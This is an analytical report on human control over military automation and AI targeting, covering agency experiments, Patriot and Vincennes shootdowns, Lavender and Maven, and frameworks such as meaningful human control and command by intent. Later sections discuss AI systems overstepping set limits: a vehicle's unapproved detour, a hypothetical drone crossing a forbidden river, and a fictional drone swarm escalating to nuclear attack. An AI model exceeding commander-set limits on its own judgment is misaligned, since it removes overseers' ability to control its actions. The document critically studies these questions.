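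Assistance can make people feel more in control while reducing their actual control. Vantrepotte and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and others in which people tried to move a pointer to a target while a computer ignored their wrong commands. They felt more in control than when the computer carried out every command, presumably because the pointer went where they wanted. In a later study by Ueda and others, people's feeling of control grew along with performance as automation increased, but fell once the computer did more than about 90 per cent of the work and they could no longer credit themselves with the success.

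Software that silently corrects a commander's clumsy orders can make the commander feel skilful, and the commander may not learn how much the software was contributing until it stops correcting them.

Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested 180 people online while they kept either two or eight letters in mind. One group produced a sound by pressing a key whenever they liked, another pressed it when the computer prompted them, and for the third the computer produced the sound. People then reproduced the interval by pressing the spacebar twice. On average, the first group made it 29 milliseconds too short, the second 31 too long and the third 84 too long. The heavier memory load affected only the prompted group, whose average error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds.

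A busy commander who acts when the software requests approval is closest to that middle group. If the result holds for command, a heavy workload would weaken the feeling of control most when the human and the machine share the work. But remembering eight letters for a few seconds is much less demanding than running a battle.

The effect of delay is inconsistent. In the aircraft simulator, automation made no difference at the shortest delay. In the experiment by Zanatto and colleagues, people prompted by the computer showed stronger signs of agency when the sound came more than two seconds after the press. Zanatto and colleagues recommend that systems give information about two seconds before the user has to act. That advice goes beyond their experiment, which varied the time between the press and the sound, not between the prompt and the press.

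The method has a more basic limit for studying command, because it works only over short delays. Earlier research found that changes in the sense of agency no longer measurably affect time perception when the effect comes more than about four seconds after the action. Caspar and colleagues therefore did not use interval estimates in their brain-scanning study, where delays were as long as six seconds. In Parakh and Feigh's naval game, an order could take a minute or more to show its full effect, and a real order to search a valley could take an hour. In such cases, researchers would have to rely on what commanders say or find another measure.

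In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested messages that tell the operator what the system is about to do, using an aircraft supervision task in two experiments. The messages made people more willing to accept what the system did and improved their performance. According to Vantrepotte and colleagues, they also strengthened people's sense of agency.

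A drone commander who sees the notice "Drone 3 will leave the road in 20 seconds to refuel" can send another drone to cover the road instead of discovering the gap later. But greater acceptance of the system is an improvement only if the system is right. If Drone 3 is about to make a mistake, the notice helps only if the commander recognises the mistake in time to stop it. Otherwise, it may make the commander more comfortable with a bad plan.

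### Agency, or only cause and effect?

All conclusions drawn from estimated intervals depend on the assumption that binding reflects the sense of agency. Many researchers now doubt this and think the interval seems shorter only because people believe one event caused the other.

The original case for agency came from involuntary movements. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes how Patrick Haggard and colleagues triggered people's movements with a magnetic pulse to the brain. The interval before the tone then seemed longer instead of shorter, which suggested that binding requires an intended action. But binding also disappeared when experimenters led people to believe that their action had not caused the tone, which suggests that believing in a causal link matters too.

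*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* shows how causation alone could produce both results. In the model, people expect a certain interval between a cause and its effect. If they judge that two events are causally linked, their estimate of the interval shifts towards the one they expect. Suppose someone's senses register 500 milliseconds between a press and a tone, but they expect 200. If the two figures have equal weight, the person perceives 350. Someone who thinks the events are unrelated has no reason to adjust the estimate and perceives 500. If people sense an involuntary twitch late, the interval they register may be shorter than the one they expect, so the same adjustment lengthens their estimate.

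Experiments have also found binding without any intended action. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that early studies used flawed methods, that later ones found comparable binding without intention, and that any effect of intention was small. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* describes causation as necessary and sufficient for binding in adults. In a study of children aged 4 to 11, it made little difference to binding whether the child or a machine started the chain of events. But some studies of adults have found stronger binding for people's own actions than for actions they observed.

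The causal account easily explains the commanders' estimates. A woman who ordered a shock and a woman who only watched both saw the same key press cause the same tone, so both should have perceived the same interval. The same goes for the second experiment, in which the commander's press led to a tone whether or not the computer scrambled her order. On this account, the estimates of 477 and 475 milliseconds are not evidence either way about whether giving orders feels like acting.

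The causal account has more trouble explaining the subordinates' results. Their key press caused the tone both under orders and in free choice, yet their estimates rose from 437 milliseconds in free choice to 487 under orders. A defender of the account could reply that people under orders see the order as the real cause and their own press as only an intermediate step. That may be true, but it makes the two accounts hard to tell apart, since seeing oneself as the real cause is a large part of what people mean by agency.

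The dispute affects the aircraft experiment least, because participants rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. Those ratings fell with automation, and this result does not depend on the intervals. The experiment is good evidence that people see themselves as less of a cause when a machine does more, but weaker evidence that the feeling of acting changes in any further way.

Perceived causation could still be worth measuring in command. *Sense of agency in joint action* (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which one person's action triggers another's. Leaders showed binding between their own action and the follower's, but not for the final outcome. Similarly, a commander might feel that they sent the aircraft but not that they hit the ship. The review also reports that when a computer or robot replaced a human partner in a joint task, people showed no binding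 even for their own part. The 2022 shock study found no such difference between a robot and a human, perhaps because commanding a human had already removed any binding.

### Does feeling in control make people intervene better?

Engineers would have a strong reason to preserve the feeling of control if it made supervisors quicker to notice faults and more willing to stop them. This is plausible, because people who feel that an outcome is theirs may watch it more closely. In the military studies, the brain's early response to the tone was weaker on average when people followed orders than when they chose for themselves. Caspar and colleagues take this to mean that people under orders process the results of their actions less fully.

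But the same studies show that the two don't always change together. Senior cadets gave longer estimates under orders, which suggests a weaker sense of agency, while their brain response to the tone stayed about as strong as when they chose freely.

An equally plausible argument against a sense of control is that someone who feels in control has less reason to check. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* presumably felt in control while their ship drifted off course. When a computer ignored people's wrong commands, they felt more in control because they couldn't see their own errors. Dietvorst's participants became more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust it slightly.

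None of the experiments settles whether feeling in control improves performance. Berberian and colleagues left the link between the two to future research. Le Goff and colleagues found that people performed better with messages from the system, but the messages told people what the system would do next as well as giving them a feeling of control, and that information could improve performance by itself.

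The 2022 study provides the strongest hint that the feeling affects behaviour. Participants with stronger binding ordered fewer shocks (a correlation of 0.44 between the length of the estimates and the number of shocks), as did those who said they felt more responsible. Feeling like the author of a harm may restrain people, or considerate people may both take responsibility and avoid giving shocks. Either way, deciding not to hurt someone is different from noticing that a machine is about to do so. Caspar and colleagues wanted to learn whether a strong sense of agency helps soldiers refuse illegitimate orders, but too few participants disobeyed for them to find out.

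An experiment could separate the feeling of control from the information supervisors have. All participants would supervise the same software with the same display, but half would have to press a button to start each plan, while for the others the plan would start by itself at the same moment. The button could not let participants delay or cancel the plan, so pressing it would be the only difference between the groups. Later the software would send a vehicle the wrong way. Participants with the button should notice the fault sooner if the feeling of control makes people better supervisors, and later if it mainly reassures them.

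## What do real military operations show about control and reliance?

In an experiment, researchers can plant an error and count how many people miss it. Real operations rarely provide such a count, because armed forces mostly investigate cases that ended badly, and they often investigate themselves and keep part of the findings secret. But the people in these cases were doing their actual jobs with lives at stake, and some inquiries reconstructed their decisions almost second by second.

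### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and shoots down those it classifies as threats. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight off nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far less other traffic could be confused with a target.

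During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of the nine caused damage. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

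The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's flight path met those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's radio query, had a fault that the pilot and navigator didn't know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about what else was in the sky.

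The crew fired. They had followed the rules, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence either, the American Forces Press Service reported in 2004.

The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was hit on 2 April. By Hawley's account, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could check before anything fired. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was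 ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile homed in on the F/A-18.

Central Command's account differs from Hawley's. According to the summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed, and the centre then ordered the launch. In this account the officers meant to fire but were misinformed, whereas in Hawley's the software turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot. Hawley's version would be a failure in how AI carries out orders, which no study of AI advice would reveal.

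The Tornado case is also hard to classify. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, which resembles accepting bad advice. Hawley, however, blames the Army's use of automatic mode for both losses. The Defense Science Board's task force noted that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

Its figures help to explain why trusting the system was risky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the operation's 30 days. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, its screens would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. A system can therefore classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18 per cent, hit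 friendly aircraft.

After the second loss, the Air Force required the batteries to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. This restored human control, but Hawley says it in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. There were no more missiles to shoot at after the change.

### The USS Vincennes

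On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar and correctly displayed its position, speed and altitude. The crew had to work out what the aircraft was, and Captain Will Rogers decided whether to fire.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Rogers decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. During that time, he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of his ship's guns was out of action. The ship's recordings differ sharply from what the crew reported afterwards.

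| | Recorded by the ship's system at launch | Reported by the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A type that civilian aircraft use | A type that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The crew first misidentified the airliner. An operator picked up a military signal and announced an F-14. His equipment didn't follow the airliner automatically, so the signal may have come from another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had just left. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, so anyone who looked at it saw the crew's own mistake displayed as information.

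Later, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists who joined the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of what is happening reject data that don't fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking the readout in front of him. He said later that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

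Some people did get it right. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged the aircraft harmless, though his decision was easier because it wasn't heading for his ship.

Before the shootdown, the crew overlooked or misread accurate measurements, and the layout of the displays made these mistakes easier to make. This was under-reliance in a broad sense. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but the official record doesn't support this. Aegis gave no correct recommendation for the crew to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

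The American officers who reviewed the case also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and not answering warnings. The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. It rejected Iran's accusation that the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately.

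### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Both are advising AI, since a human decides whether to approve each target. People disagree about how much thought goes into that approval.

*Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, by U.S. Army War College professors Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, quotes two people who used Lavender. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The other said the targets never ended, because there were always "another 36,000 waiting".

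The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. In 2024 it described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. But they say this in a footnote, based on a later news report, and don't set out the evidence.

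These accounts conflict on how long approvals took, but both could be partly true. If commanders decide that a certain level of confidence is enough, an analyst may need only a few seconds to confirm that a target meets it. The analyst would then be following the rules, whether or not the rules are acceptable. The quotations don't show how many approved targets were wrong, so they can't give a rate of over-reliance to compare with the laboratory figures.

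The time people can spend reviewing each target depends heavily on staffing. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 36,000 in 200 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 6,000 hours, or 25 analysts working eight hours a day for 30 days. Some targets would move in the meantime, and ten minutes may not be enough to find a mistake. Still, a long list creates pressure to hurry only if commanders want to get through it quickly with the people they have.

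### Maven in the war against Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps US forces plan strikes. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it in the 2026 war against Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). How it worked is disputed. The Air Force Times reported that Claude, a language model built into Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes one such account of Claude's role as inaccurate.

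Commanders still made the final decisions, but the information reached them much faster. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. That describes the whole planning process, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a particular target.

The best-known claim about Maven predates the war. According to a summary by Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in units such as the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The summary gives no error rates for either group. With a hundredth of the staff, each person is responsible for far more targets, and fewer people can notice when a target is wrong.

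In the first 24 hours of the war, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as ten times what was possible before. The total had passed 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. That is an average of roughly 300 a day after the first day. The higher initial pace may mean that planners had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, in which case the first-day total is weak evidence of how fast people were approving new targets.

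On that first day, a missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 165 to over 170, and most of the dead were schoolchildren. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Forecast International, citing The New York Times, reports that a preliminary US investigation found the United States responsible and attributed the mistake to old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The newspaper's own analysis of satellite data showed that the school had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016.

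Semafor's sources blame humans rather than AI for the mistake. One expert in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) thought an AI error was possible but hard to establish without knowing what intelligence the system had received. If the published findings are right, the mistake was already in the data before Maven ranked any targets or anyone approved them, so a human who checked the target against the same data would have found nothing wrong. Semafor notes that newer satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison with older ones.

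Requiring human approval is therefore a weak safeguard if the human and the machine rely on the same source. Automation may still have contributed by leaving less time to look for a second source, but the findings reported so far don't establish that it did.

### Who is relying too much?

After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced much of this behaviour to decisions other people had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully fix the problem and trainers didn't teach operators about it. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. According to an Army briefing reported by Government Executive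 in 2003, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

Over-reliance is individual when someone accepts a wrong output that they had the time, information and training to question, and institutional when the organisation arranges the work so that almost anyone in that job would accept it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine another careful person with the same training in the operator's place. That person might well have fired at the Tornado, and would probably have approved the school as a target if they had seen only the old data. But a replacement for the air-threat adviser on the *Vincennes* could have looked at the readout.

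As an invented example, suppose an AI proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 50 of the mistakes if they have ten minutes per target, and 10 if they have 20 seconds. The shorter limit lets through 40 more mistakes, and training the reviewers to be more sceptical would probably not prevent most of them. The person who set the limit is responsible for those 40 in a way that the reviewers are not.

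Institutions can misjudge how reliable a system is or how many of its errors to accept. Before 2003, the Army believed Patriot was more reliable than Army tests had shown, so better information might have changed its decisions. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, Israeli commanders knew that some recommendations would be wrong and accepted the risk. Better information wouldn't necessarily have changed their decision, because the disagreement is over how many mistakes are acceptable and who should bear the consequences.

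### Is human approval too slow?

Hill and Gerras argue that humans will not be able to keep control of individual decisions in intense warfare. More sensors, large numbers of autonomous weapons and denser networks will create more decisions than people can handle, and each delay will make later decisions more out of date. People will find ways to clear the backlog, such as approving decisions in bundles, accepting whatever the AI recommends, or changing its settings without permission so that it prompts them less often. The armed forces will still claim to have a human in the loop, but the AI will be making most of the decisions, including some that nobody designed it to make.

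The argument for automation is strong in missile defence. Hawley, who is more pessimistic about automation than he used to be, accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who tried to control every shot. The Air Force's rule in 2003 could have led to deaths if Iraq had had more missiles.

The argument for speed is weaker for other tasks. The school in Minab was a fixed building that had been separate from the base for about a decade. Unless the strike had to happen at once, taking an hour to check newer satellite pictures would have done little harm. In Gaza, much of the reported pressure came from the length of Israel's own target list, not from an enemy AI making faster decisions. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as these tools become routine, forces may trade human consideration for speed, which can happen even where speed isn't needed.

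Even in air defence, acting faster isn't always better. The Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the battery had waited. But the battery's crew couldn't have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

Humans can also exercise control before the fighting starts, when they have more time. The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been narrower and based on what Iraq actually had. The Defense Science Board's task force wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Both measures would have worked without anyone having to think faster during that one minute. But they only protect against dangers that somebody has foreseen, and a clever enemy will look for dangers that nobody has planned for.

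Hill and Gerras support their prediction with reasoning and a few quotations, not with measurements of how commanders behave in a war between two forces that both use AI. They may well be right that people under enough pressure will approve almost anything. If so, the approval step adds little protection, and armed forces should test such a system as if it were fully automatic. Hawley reached a similar conclusion from Patriot, that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The weakness of the approval step is also a reason not to use such a system where its unsupervised error rate would be unacceptable.

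## When is human control meaningful, and what do the rules require?

When people have no time to use an approval step, they have a formal role in the process but little influence over it. Campaigners demand "meaningful human control" over weapons partly to rule out such arrangements. Many governments have adopted the phrase but disagree on what it requires, and the United States uses different words in its policy.

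### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in a 2013 paper on UK policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 asked what kind of control would count. The group wanted humans to control each individual attack, not just the decision to send a weapon out.

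Later that year it named three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need enough information about the area, the likely effects and why the system proposes a particular target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. And those who plan and launch it must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 later defended the word "meaningful" with two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. If his account is accurate, the Lavender user who called himself a stamp of approval would not have been in control under the second premise.

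Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered a more practical version in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Horowitz later co-wrote the nine-country aircraft survey, and Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted its first directive on autonomous weapons. They set three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful.
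3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its users, so that people can control its use effectively.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made a conscious decision to fire, but the other two conditions were poorly met. The crew knew little about what else was in the sky, and trainers hadn't taught operators about the errors that tests had revealed.

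None of these conditions explicitly requires that anyone can stop the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that fits weapons already in lawful use, many of which can't be called back. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements of control from earlier reviews, and one is a way to intervene, with enough time to understand the incoming information first. The other three are training and clear information, thorough testing, and accountability from design to retirement. A commander who sends well-tested drones beyond radio range could therefore meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions but not all four of these elements.

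Article 36's focus on "individual attacks" raises a similar difficulty. If six drones destroy three missile launchers in two hours, a lawyer could count one attack or three. The commander's order at the start covers all three strikes if they count as one attack, but if they count as three, the commander made no separate decision about any of them.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their account of human control on moral responsibility. They took John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own, and adapted it into two conditions for machines.

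**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system includes both the humans and the software. If it meets this condition, it would not attack when there was a good reason not to.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others could fairly hold them responsible.

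Suppose the commander's six drones, sent into a valley to look for a missile launcher, are now armed. For the next two hours, they may attack any launcher they find there without the commander's approval. The commander has trained with them, knows their usual mistakes and has checked that nobody lives in the valley. A drone holds its fire if it detects any other vehicle near a launcher. The commander can watch the drones' video and call them off.

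Both conditions hold, even though no human approves any target. Now change the facts.

| Change to the example | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A bus stops beside a launcher, and the drone holds its fire | Holds | Holds |
| Families on foot shelter beside a launcher. The software looks only for vehicles, but the commander sees them and calls the drones off | Holds | Holds |
| The same, but the enemy has jammed the link | Fails | Holds |
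| No families and no jamming, but the supplier changed the software overnight, nobody has examined the new version, and a substitute commander believes the drones are unarmed | Holds, if the new version works as well | Fails |
| The same, but a senior officer knew all this and sent the drones anyway | Holds | Holds |

In the second case, the software can't recognise a reason to stop, but the commander can, so the system as a whole still tracks that reason. When jamming cuts off the commander, nothing left in the system can respond to families on foot, so tracking fails. The tracing condition is still met because the commander knew that the software looked only for vehicles and that the link might fail. The commander took that risk and can answer for it.

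In the fourth case the drones behave well, but nobody knows enough to predict that they will. The substitute can't fairly be blamed for an attack they had no reason to expect. The supplier's engineers might satisfy the condition if they understood their change and knew where the drones were going, but they hadn't examined the change. In the last case the responsible person is someone other than the commander on duty, which the theory allows.

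The theory also explains how a human can approve every target without having meaningful control. If the preliminary findings about the school in Minab are right, tracking failed there even with a human in the loop, because neither the humans nor the software responded to the fact that the building was a school.

This is better than asking whether a human pressed a button, but it leaves a lot to judgement. No system responds to every relevant reason, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't give a threshold for how many it must respond to. People in the chain may also have conflicting reasons. For example, a commander may want a launcher destroyed at once, while the designers built in a delay for checking. A drone that obeys a commander who wants to kill civilians responds to the commander's wishes, but not to the moral reasons that tracking is meant to cover.

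Engineers could partly test tracking by running the same mission in a simulator and changing one fact at a time, as in the table, to see whether the drones respond to buses, ambulances or soldiers who surrender. These tests would cover only the facts that the engineers think to change.

Tracing is harder to test because it depends on people. A training certificate shows what the commander understood on the day of the course, but after hours of watching drones that rarely fail, the same commander may no longer know what the drones are doing. A weak sense of agency doesn't excuse the commander, since tracing concerns whether blame would be fair, not how the act felt. An organisation could name a responsible officer for every system and give none of them the time or information to understand it. That would meet a legal demand for a named person, but not the tracing condition, because it would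 be unfair to blame those officers.

### Control over the whole targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied military targeting, thought much of the debate had the wrong starting point. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that control is spread across the targeting process, in which many people make decisions long before anyone releases a weapon. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, but other people have chosen the building, studied who lives nearby and calculated the blast. The pilot alone has little control, yet it would be odd to conclude that no human controlled the strike.

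NATO divides the process into six phases. The table compares an ordinary planned strike with the drones in the valley.

| Phase | Planned air strike | Drones that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | Commander decides what the strike should achieve | The same |
| Developing targets | Analysts study a particular building | Analysts describe a type of target and study the valley |
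| Matching weapons to targets | Planners estimate the damage around that building | Planners estimate the damage around a typical launcher |
| Deciding and assigning forces | Commander approves the strike | Commander approves an area, a time limit and a type of target |
| Carrying out the mission | Crew checks conditions and releases the bomb | Drones find, choose and attack launchers |
| Assessing the result | Analysts study the damage | Analysts may first have to find out what the drones attacked |

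Ekelhof's view fits the evidence from Patriot, where the most useful controls would have been narrower criteria and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Armed forces also get credit under this view for careful work that the operator doesn't see. An investigator who looks only at the last minute before a strike will miss most of the decisions that shaped it.

But control in the earlier phases is limited by the information available then. In a planned strike, analysts can check whether a school stands next to the building because they know which building it is. In the valley, nobody knows where the launchers will be, so the humans make general decisions and the drones make the specific ones later, with newer information. Giving the drones more freedom to choose targets therefore weakens the earlier controls that might have made up for the lack of a human at the end.

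Spreading control over many people can also leave nobody with enough of it. Each person may assume that someone in another phase has checked the data. Ekelhof's account describes well how control works in practice, but it needs something like the tracing condition to stop an organisation from describing its process whenever it is asked who is responsible.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the word "control" is the problem. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a human commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and an AI system decides how to carry out the mission. This applies the tradition of commander's intent to machines. Kate Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 with a different model, borrowed from medicine. She suggested that commanders could authorise a set of well-defined actions in advance, much as patients can write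 instructions for treatment in case they later can't speak.

Like the panellists who discussed robot swarms, Hepworth and colleagues argue that an enemy can jam the radio link and that waiting for a human takes time. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command, and so have rules about a commander's duties when someone else carries out the order.

Hepworth and colleagues' case against meaningful human control depends on a narrow definition of it. They define it in broad terms as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and say that it assumes micromanagement. That may be fair to some official definitions, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions don't require an operator to watch every move. The drones in the valley can satisfy both conditions while acting alone, and the commander's order to them is a good example of what Hepworth and colleagues call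 command, so command is closer to meaningful human control than the new name suggests.

They also reject the worry that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a system. Such a chain does always exist, but tracing requires more, since the chain could consist entirely of people who didn't understand the software and had no way to find out how it worked.

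Hepworth and colleagues are optimistic about how well machines fit the model. In 2020 Robert Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, assessed whether machines could follow the principles of mission command, the army doctrine built on commander's intent. He answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They base this on a literature review, recent advances in AI and a fictional mission they wrote themselves. The mission illustrates what they have in mind but doesn't show that a machine can do it. They acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's side of shared understanding.

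### When the limits don't fit the case

The most serious objection to command by intent is that limits set in advance can't cover a case nobody foresaw. The fictional mission happens to test this objection, and the result is less reassuring than the paper suggests.

In the story, an unmanned ground vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes:

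- a fast one over open ground,
- a partly covered one,
- a slow and well-hidden one.

The commander chooses the second option and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above normal. If a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

Dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, and the vehicle reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it's in a radio dead zone and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through and approves.

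Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative of the kind expected from a human team. That is reasonable for this mission. The vehicle was acting on the mission's purpose, which was to save a life, and waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier. But the commander had limited the vehicle's freedom in order to have a say in any large deviation. The vehicle put the purpose above the limit, and the approval came too late to prevent the deviation.

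Suppose the drones in the same example are armed, and the commander orders them to stay on the near side of the river. A launcher drives across a bridge and the communications link fails. One drone infers that the mission's purpose is to destroy launchers, so it follows and attacks. The commander may have set the limit only to keep the search area small, in which case crossing the river does little harm, or because there is a refugee camp on the other side. The drone can't distinguish these cases unless someone gave it the reason for the limit, and approving the attack afterwards can't undo any deaths.

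James Johnson imagines a far worse example in an opinion piece for the European Leadership Network. Chinese drones supporting an invasion of Taiwan lose contact with their controllers while running low on power. Underwater drones alert them to an American carrier group, and they order an attack on their own. The exchange ends with a nuclear explosion high above the Pacific. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such escalation is likely, but it illustrates how exceeding a limit can have far worse consequences than a 7 per cent delay.

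One answer is to separate limits that the machine may relax, such as the journey time, from limits that it may never cross, such as the river. When a case fits none of the instructions, the machine would fall back on a default, and the right default depends on the task. An armed drone would usually hold fire and come home. Stopping would be a bad default for the ambulance, and in missile defence, holding fire can also lead to deaths.

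If the drones stop by default whenever they lose contact, an enemy can defeat them by jamming their communications, which is one of the main dangers Hepworth and colleagues want to avoid. A compromise would let the drones continue with targets that clearly fit the order and stop only when something doesn't. But the software would then have to notice when a situation is unusual, which trained systems may fail to do.

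The other answer is to keep missions short and small. Suppose that a case nobody foresaw comes up at random, on average once in every 50 drone-hours. Six drones flying for two hours make 12 drone-hours, so the expected number of such cases is 0.24, and the chance of at least one is about 21 per cent (1 − e^−0.24). If the same drones fly for 24 hours (144 drone-hours), the chance rises to about 94 per cent. The commander's intent and limits are the same in both missions, but in the longer one the drones are very likely to meet a case that those instructions don't cover.

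Human subordinates also meet unforeseen cases, and armies value mission command partly because people handle them well. So the objection shows that limits set beforehand can't be the only safeguard for a machine that may not detect when they no longer make sense, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Human command is more plausible for a two-hour mission in an empty valley than for a week-long one over a city.

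### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

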